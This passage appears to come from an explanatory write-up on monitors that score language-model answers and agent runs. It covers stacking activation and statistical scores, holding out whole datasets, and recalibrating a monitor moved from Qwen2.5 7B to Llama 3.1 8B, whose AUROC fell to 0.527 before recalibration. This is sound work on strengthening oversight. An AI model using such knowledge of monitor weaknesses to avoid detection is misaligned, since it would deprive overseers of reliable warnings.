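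A few labels from the new task would help more than a different rule. Sill and colleagues recommend fitting the second model to a small sample from the new setting, if available, then retraining the scorers on all the data. With 100 labelled answers, each weight in the example would have a standard error of about 0.1. If sampling error gave the useless activation score a weight of 0.1 and the statistics had a weight of 0.35, the AUROC would still be 0.69. McKenzie and colleagues found that 32 labelled examples from a new setting were enough to improve their probes, even though the probes have thousands of weights.

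Without such labels, a designer who has several training datasets can hold out a whole dataset at a time instead of random answers, so that the second model learns from scores on unfamiliar tasks. In the earlier case where only the activations get worse on a new task, stacking would give the statistics 38% of the influence with random folds and about 81% with whole datasets held out. This works only if the task in use differs from the training datasets in roughly the way those datasets differ from each other. Ha and Vo's six datasets would be enough to try it.

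Reweighting scores can't help if the scores have become meaningless. When Dubey applied a monitor calibrated on Qwen2.5 7B to agents running Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.527 and it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey recalibrated it on healthy runs from the new model, its AUROC was 0.885.
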